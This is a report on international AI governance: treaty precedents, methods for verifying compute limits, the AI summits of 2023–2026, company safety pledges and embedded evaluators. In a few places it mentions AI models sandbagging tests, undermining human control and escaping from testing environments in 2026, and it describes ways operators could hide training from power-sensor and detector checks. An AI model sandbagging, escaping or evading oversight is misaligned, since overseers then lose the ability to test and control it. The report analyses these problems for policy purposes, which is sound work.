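Most countries would give up little by joining, because they could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. They would also gain little from the technology offer if they could already rent or download good models. They lack a say, and a council that starts with two members would not give them one. India's charge that the NPT is discriminatory applies less to MIRI's draft, since the training ban would cover the United States and China from the start. But those two countries would keep their existing models, most of the chips and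 control of the council.

### Other models for particular tasks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each country's regulator applies them. National authorities license the airlines, which is why Trager and colleagues used ICAO as one of their models. Aviation also has a good system for learning from accidents. Under ICAO's rules, investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and their reports go to other countries. The same approach would suit AI incident reporting, where companies fear that an honest report will be used against them in court.

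ICAO's standards matter because airlines have to land abroad. A country whose regulator fails an audit risks losing routes, which usually gets its government's attention. An AI company can serve foreign customers over the internet, so other governments would need a way to block it to enforce similar standards. Aviation is also a poor guide to the AI race between the great powers, because ICAO has never had to persuade a country to stop developing better aircraft.

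The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model when the aim is to ban a particular use of AI. In force since 1997, it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon but allows the same chemical for industry or medicine. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü led until 2018, regularly visit private chemical plants. All members gave up their chemical weapons on equal terms, and the last declared stockpile had been destroyed by 2023. Governments could write a similar rule against using AI to design a pathogen.

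However, for more than 25 years no government used the treaty's strongest tool, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The organisation's council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining. Major armies had also come to believe that these weapons had limited military value, which made them far easier to give up than frontier AI would be.

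The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published evidence but has no inspectors and makes no rules. Governments approve the scientists' summary line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the findings later. The UN's AI Panel has a similar purpose, and this approach suits the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. But a full round of climate reports takes five to seven years, and an AI assessment on that schedule would describe models no longer in use.

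The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which The Elders also cite, offers the best precedent for enforcement through trade. Its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every country eventually joined, partly because a handful of companies made most of the chemicals and had started to develop replacements, whereas nobody has a safe replacement for frontier AI.

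A single agency might coordinate AI governance better than several bodies with overlapping jobs. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws on the history of other international regimes and warns that a central body can also be slow and brittle, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none. These risks are a reason to start with the tasks that aviation and climate bodies already do well, and to delay creating a central agency until governments can agree on what it would forbid.

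## Whether an AI agreement could be verified, 2023–2026

Most plans for an AI agency or treaty depend on inspectors being able to tell whether governments keep their promises, and experts disagree about whether they could. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives estimates for building the checks into AI hardware. They range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

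### What an inspector has to find out

To enforce a limit on frontier AI, an inspector would have to know who holds the advanced chips, what they use them for, and whether the resulting models meet an agreed standard.

Chips are the easiest part of an AI system to track because they are physical objects and, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are much harder, since anyone with access can copy them.

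Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector at a nuclear plant can wipe a surface for traces of plutonium, but someone standing in the same room as a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one of two long reviews of the field from July 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that inspectors would have to confirm both that an operator's account of its computing is true and that it leaves nothing out, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one.

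Judging the models themselves is even harder. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concluded in March that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. The other review, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), lists "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a stand-in for danger because AI safety is too poorly understood to test for danger directly.

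### How many chips a large training run takes

A common threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of that size in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so its realistic speed is about 4 × 10¹⁴.

Chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

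Chips have become faster since then. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the proposal that started much of this research, assumed that chips a few years later would have a rated speed of 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about right for a leading chip in 2026. At the same 40% efficiency, each chip would do 1.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and the run would need about 9,600 chips.

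The run would also need less power on newer chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If a 2026 chip draws 1,200 watts, and the servers, network and cooling double the total, the run would need about 40 megawatts on H100s and about 23 on the newer chips. These rough estimates fit the measurements in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which found that the A100, the chip before the H100, used 1.1 to 2.2 trillionths of a joule for each 16-bit operation. At that rate, the chips alone would need 13 to 25 megawatts. A 23-megawatt building is easy to see from above, but many ordinary data centres use as much power.

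### Why operations are harder to count than plutonium

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold weaker each year. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could match the 10²⁶-operation model two years later with a ninth of the computing, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That training run would take roughly 1,100 chips 100 days, and the threshold would not cover it. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to monitor far more developers, most of them harmless.

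A threshold also has to specify which computing counts. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover this model if it counted only initial training. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July, would cover it, because its 10²⁶ threshold includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither rule counts the computing used to run the model. Many models do better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer, so a developer can improve a model's performance with computing that does not count towards the threshold.

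Nuclear inspectors have a much more stable unit. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, so the IAEA's 8 kg threshold is still useful decades later. An inspector who arrives late can still weigh the plutonium, but chips look the same after a computation as they did before, so an inspector checking them later would need a record of it.

### The main methods

Inspectors would have to combine several methods, because each one misses something important.

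| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who bought each chip | Chips sold earlier or smuggled; what any chip computes | Proposed; export controls already use some customer checks |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centres | Small sites; what any site computes | In use, without a treaty |
| Training records | How a developer trained a declared model | Work that nobody recorded | Proposed; small pilot under way |
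| Security features on chips | What code a chip ran | Tampering by a capable state | Some features on sale; treaty version proposed |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip's work looks like what its operator declared | The total amount of computing, without other checks | Demonstrated on single chips |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a data centre | Work whose results stay inside | Designed; small pilot under way |
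| On-site inspection | The number and condition of chips | What they are computing | Possible now; no AI treaty requires it |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans and hidden projects | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Ready to use |

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would start at the factory, where each chip gets a serial number. Owners would report every sale, and inspectors would sometimes check that a chip was still where it should be. New chips would be much easier to register than old ones. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might not be able to find. Shavit and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) both leave out gaming chips, although Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

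An inspector could check a chip's rough location without a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 km from the server. This would expose many smuggled chips, though it would not identify the building they are in. Export officials do not use the method yet, but it needs no new technology.

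Satellites and electricity records can help find data centres that nobody declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists both among its ten methods, with thermal imaging and customs data. Satellites worked well for missile silos, but AI sites may be harder to pick out. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors could not concentrate on the largest buildings.

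Cloud companies could check their customers, much as banks do. Under one plan in the UN brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before renting out the chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this would miss organisations that use their own chips.

### Checking what the chips did

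Shavit proposes that a chip's built-in software pause it at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and copy the part of the AI model then in its memory as a record. The operator would keep the copy, and the inspector would get only a hash, a short string of characters computed from the copy. Anyone who later sees the copy can check whether it matches the hash, but the hash does not reveal what the copy contains.

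The operator would also keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. If an inspector asked about a hash, the operator would have to show the record of a training run that produced the matching copy of the model. Repeating the run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector would test only parts of it. Researchers still need to show that these partial tests would expose a forged record.

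Inspectors could catch a large training run without checking every chip, because a single chip could expose it. Suppose a banned run used 9,600 of the world's 10 million chips. A chip picked at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having taken part. The chance of missing the run after *n* checks would be 0.99904ⁿ, which falls to 10% after about 2,400 checks.

Shavit's harder target was to catch any run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If the world had 10 million of the faster chips, this would require about 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

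This makes the staffing look manageable, but only if the chips' records can be trusted, and many older chips lack the security features needed for that. AI chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and Shavit found no simple way for a chip to distinguish this work from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, which would leave room for cheating.

### Devices on and beside the chips

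Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every attack by a state. Adding new checks to chips would take years. Harack and colleagues also note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese inspectors would therefore have to trust an American design, or American inspectors a Chinese one. Separate devices placed near the chips could be much simpler, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them within months.

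The best test result so far comes from a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only what permitted work looks like, which was answering queries or sitting idle, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 periods of model training hidden among ordinary queries, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

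In two earlier tests in 2026, summarised by Kimpson, software learned to recognise AI training from examples. Accuracy reached 97% and 98%, but in one of the tests detection fell to 43% against a disguise that was new to the software. If the software instead learns only the permitted work, its developers don't have to predict every disguise.

The newer method and its test also have limitations. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, tiny by frontier standards, and the operator in the test did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The method also needs an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the sensor can miss hidden training without any sign to the inspector that something is wrong. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 9,600 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms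 at once, since large training runs use thousands of chips, but the test did not cover this.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on how the chip performs it, so an operator could do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for something else. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work power readings could not rule out on A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. In real runs, the team hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Several checks and assumptions brought the worst case down to 0.059, but one of them requires a trusted reading of the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can get today.

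Even a fraction of 0.059 is a lot of computation in a large data centre. Over 100 days, 100,000 of the faster chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations at their full rated speed. If the same 5.9% limit applied to them, it would amount to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than the threshold. Large plutonium plants have a similar problem, but their accountants can work with measurement errors of a fraction of 1%.

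### Inspectors and whistleblowers

On-site inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. Outside evaluators already work inside some AI companies at the companies' invitation, but a treaty would have to settle who can demand a visit. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues that countries have not requested challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. That would remove a political obstacle only if the sensors gave far fewer false alarms than Kimpson's did.

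Staff may notice violations that monitoring instruments do not detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to their employer. A company with thousands of employees would probably struggle to keep a banned frontier project secret, while a military laboratory can choose its staff carefully and punish anyone who talks.

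### Inspection and secrecy

A frontier model may cost billions of dollars to develop, and a rival that copied it would get most of the benefit. Governments also have secrets to protect, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or total computing power of a country's chips could reveal strategic information. Soviet leaders raised a similar objection to nuclear inspections in 1946.

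Several proposals would let the operator keep its data and show the inspector only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash whatever passed through. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

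The operator could also watch the inspector's line to confirm that only hashes left the building. Hidden training could still happen inside, but the operator would have trouble sending the finished model out through the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

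Someone still has to check the original data. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the countries would build and guard together. The operator would bring its encrypted data, the inspector would bring secret tests, and only the results would leave the building. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a similar facility that would use repeated calculations and cross-checks so that neither side had to trust the other's chips. Both designs are sensible answers to the secrecy problem in principle, but a building that handled the world's most valuable models would attract major spy agencies, and a government might reasonably refuse to send its best model there.

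Rules on military AI are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and expect it would still be limited after five years of serious work. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. Exempting military data centres would make a treaty easier to sign, but it would leave the same loophole as Trager and colleagues' civilian-only plan.

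### From designs to pilots

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, though they expect operators could get around the technical checks until research advances substantially. Because the field is small, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reviews, and Baker, Brundage, Harack and Trager all took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief.

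Some of the engineering has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 account by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building a test site at a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute decides how to attack the checks, and the company does not review the plan in advance. This independence matters because both firms would benefit from demand for verification. Amodo reports that the institute will also publish negative findings.

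Both leading AI powers would still need to accept any equipment that works. Chinese and Western researchers say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) that this will require more testing and more contact with officials and companies.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026). If governments wait for a crisis to fund these tools, they will probably enter negotiations with little more than satellites, site visits and whistleblowers to verify an agreement.

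## AI summits and company pledges, 2023–2026

There is no treaty on frontier AI, so governments have mostly relied on companies' promises. Companies made many of these promises at a series of summits that Britain started in 2023. Over the first four summits, the main subject moved from catastrophic risk to investment and access to AI.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain kept the first summit small, with guests from 28 countries, the EU, leading AI companies, universities and campaign groups. It invited China despite objections from some politicians in the governing Conservative party.

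Every country present, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but they themselves promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country. A government could sign without changing any law, which probably helps explain why none refused.

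On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with several leading developers that public bodies should help test new models before and after release. Britain had just launched what ministers told Parliament was the world's first AI Safety Institute. The British government also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the science of AI safety.

Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to let the institute test their models before release had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute had no legal power to require this testing.

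### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, partly online. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a short declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals (reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day 27 countries and the EU agreed on a ministerial statement, but China did not join them, according to the law firm Freshfields. The ministers wanted to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

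The most important result was a set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 16 companies signed them, including Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the total had reached 20 by February 2025.

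A company that signs agrees to set a threshold for intolerable risk and to assess its models against it throughout development and use. It also agrees to explain which safeguards it would add as a model approached the threshold, and what it would do if they fell short. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model, a promise that Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* highlighted. The company makes named people responsible for meeting these commitments and publishes its framework, though it can withhold commercially sensitive details.

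Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could guide a biology student with no laboratory experience through making a known virus. It gives one group of students the model and another group only a search engine, and the first group gets much further. The developer then adds a filter that blocks such questions, hires people to try to defeat it, decides the filter works well enough and releases the model. A rival might set its threshold at help with making viruses that do not yet exist, and release an equally capable model without a filter. Both companies would have kept their pledge, because each chose its own threshold and assessed its own model.

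Shared thresholds would have prevented this. Governments did not agree on any in Paris, and companies went on using their own.

### Paris, February 2025

France invited far more people, and participants came from over 100 countries, according to the statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI and covered only civilian uses. China and India signed it, and *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories.

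The United States and Britain refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that the American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit about "excessive regulation". A stronger text might have won Britain over, but it would have been even harder for the United States to accept.

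CSIS writes that the summit's broad guest list made consensus much more difficult but helped France attract interest in its AI industry. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Krishnamurthy writes in *AI Action Summit* that discussion of AI risks suffered, and also reports on sessions about AI's energy demands.

Many of the new participants had good reasons to prefer the broader agenda. A country with no frontier developer cannot do much about how OpenAI trains its models, but it can try to get data centres, skilled jobs and cheaper access to AI. However, the broader agenda meant that nobody followed up the unfinished work from Seoul. Companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but the governments there did not set up any way to judge the frameworks.

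### New Delhi in 2026 and Geneva in 2027

India held the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It was also by far the largest. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of participants and delegates from more than 100 countries, and describes a decisive shift in focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits.

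The New Delhi Declaration contains voluntary principles under seven headings that the organisers called "Chakras", according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. They include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, training, and secure and trusted systems. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU, had endorsed the declaration when the summit closed. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

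Washington and London could both sign this time partly because the declaration required little of them. It is voluntary and stresses respect for national sovereignty. About three times as many parties endorsed it as endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but agreeing on principles for access and growth is little evidence that they agree about dangerous models. Nolan's headline gave equal weight to the declaration and a "$200 billion boost".

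Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. When the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced it in New Delhi, the plan was to focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Parmelin also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. By August the official priorities had become prosperity for all and trustworthy use, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Legal rules are no longer the stated focus, though they could still come up under trustworthy use.

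Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, is leading preparations for the 2027 summit in Geneva. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

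### The White House and Hiroshima pledges

Companies began making safety pledges before Bletchley. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people attack their models in search of flaws, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who found weaknesses. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024.

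The G7 governments published a similar code of conduct in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process, named after the city where they held their summit that May. Its 11 actions include testing for risks before release, reporting incidents and protecting personal data. The code is voluntary too, but the G7 asked the OECD to collect reports from companies that follow it. The OECD launched a seven-section questionnaire in February 2025, and 20 organisations, many of them Japanese, had published answers by that April.

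The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare because they all answer the same questions in public. But the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, so a company could describe an excellent testing process that its engineers skip when a release is late, and readers of its report would not know.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the first White House pledges. In October 2023, the founders and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The fund is useful to university researchers but tiny compared with what the same companies spend on building models. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024. The forum's staff publish guidance on topics such as testing for biological risks.

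Only companies that develop frontier models can join, so members can discuss technical problems with others who have faced them, but no member represents the public. Neither xAI nor any Chinese company belongs, which leaves out some important developers. Those companies would not necessarily learn of a flaw they share with members through the information-sharing agreement that members signed in 2025.

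### Safety institutes that dropped the word "safety"

The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit. In Seoul, the EU and the ten countries that adopted the leaders' declaration agreed that their institutes should work together, and a network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes mostly rely on companies to give them access to models voluntarily, except for the EU's AI Office, which can demand information under the AI Act.

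Access improved after the slow start, and by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. The institutes can also do things private evaluators cannot, such as comparing a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

Governments then renamed the institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The network dropped "safety" from its name that December. The British institute gave up work on bias but kept testing for biological and cyber risks and for loss of control, so its work changed less than the new name suggests. CAISI's new mission gave more weight to helping American companies and opposing foreign rules that burden them. CAISI may still do good testing, but other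 countries have more reason to wonder whose interests its standards serve.

### The International AI Safety Report

The report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley has continued even though the summits no longer focus on safety. Bengio's team finished an interim version for Seoul, where governments resolved to support future editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A full edition followed in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

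More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). An advisory panel had one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts had the final say over the content. Unlike UN climate summaries, the report does not need line-by-line government approval. Bengio's team can therefore write more freely, but governments can also more easily ignore findings they dislike.

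The experts found that AI was still improving and was already causing harm, including through cyberattacks and misleading information. They thought progress up to 2030 might stall, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. They made no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* points out. This helps governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same evidence, but each can still decide that no action is needed.

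The International AI Safety Report added two shorter updates in late 2025, between its full editions, because AI changes too fast for a yearly report to stay current easily. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now has a similar job and a wider mandate from governments.

### Did companies keep their pledges?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' disclosures against a rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

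A score of zero for protecting model weights means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still have protected its weights and had sensible reasons for not describing its defences, while another company can score well for a published policy that its staff ignore. The scores also do not measure the pledges' effect, because some companies were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had hired outsiders to attack GPT-4 months before it signed.

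Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They found 12 published frameworks and graded them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate, or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

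A company could score 30% without breaking its promise, because the criteria go beyond the Seoul text. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, since the companies had agreed to explain when they would stop. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents rather than conduct, so a company that strictly follows a mediocre framework would score lower than one that disregards an excellent framework.

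A dispute over Google shows how hard it is to establish that a company broke a pledge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline for publishing safety information about each model, and nobody has the job of ruling on complaints.

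The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence for now, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas:

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D |
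| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The institute chose the indicators and the panel, and low grades help its campaign. The ranking is more informative than the letter grades because the same experts judged every company, but both depend on how much each company discloses.

Some of the Index's evidence comes from the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the British and American institutes and three private evaluators had worked with it on testing, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but it does not establish how freely the testers could report their findings. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team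 had to approve the published post.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies made further pledges in September 2026 because AI models had escaped from testing environments. That month Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

On 29 September six companies also signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House, separate from the 2023 commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering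 giving the accord legal force.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

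METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under this arrangement, came three weeks later. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

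Readers of that report therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. The IAEA also keeps much of what it learns about individual nuclear plants confidential, but it answers to a board of governments, and an inspected country cannot redact the agency's findings. Anthropic, by contrast, decides which evidence about itself is too sensitive to publish. Its explanation is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to rivals, but it could give the same explanation if the evidence were merely embarrassing.

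OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

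Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms of three of these arrangements differ in ways that affect what the public will learn:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
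| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; selected tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in agreed categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
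| Further limits | No company veto over findings | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can reveal | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions or refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

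OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The ban on publishing results about internal models may be the most serious limit in Transluce's agreement. A company's most capable model is often one it has not released, and the 2026 escapes happened during testing, before any customer was involved. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get Transluce's full findings, but the public and other governments will not.

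Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. An employee worried about safety would probably hesitate to raise the concern that way. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

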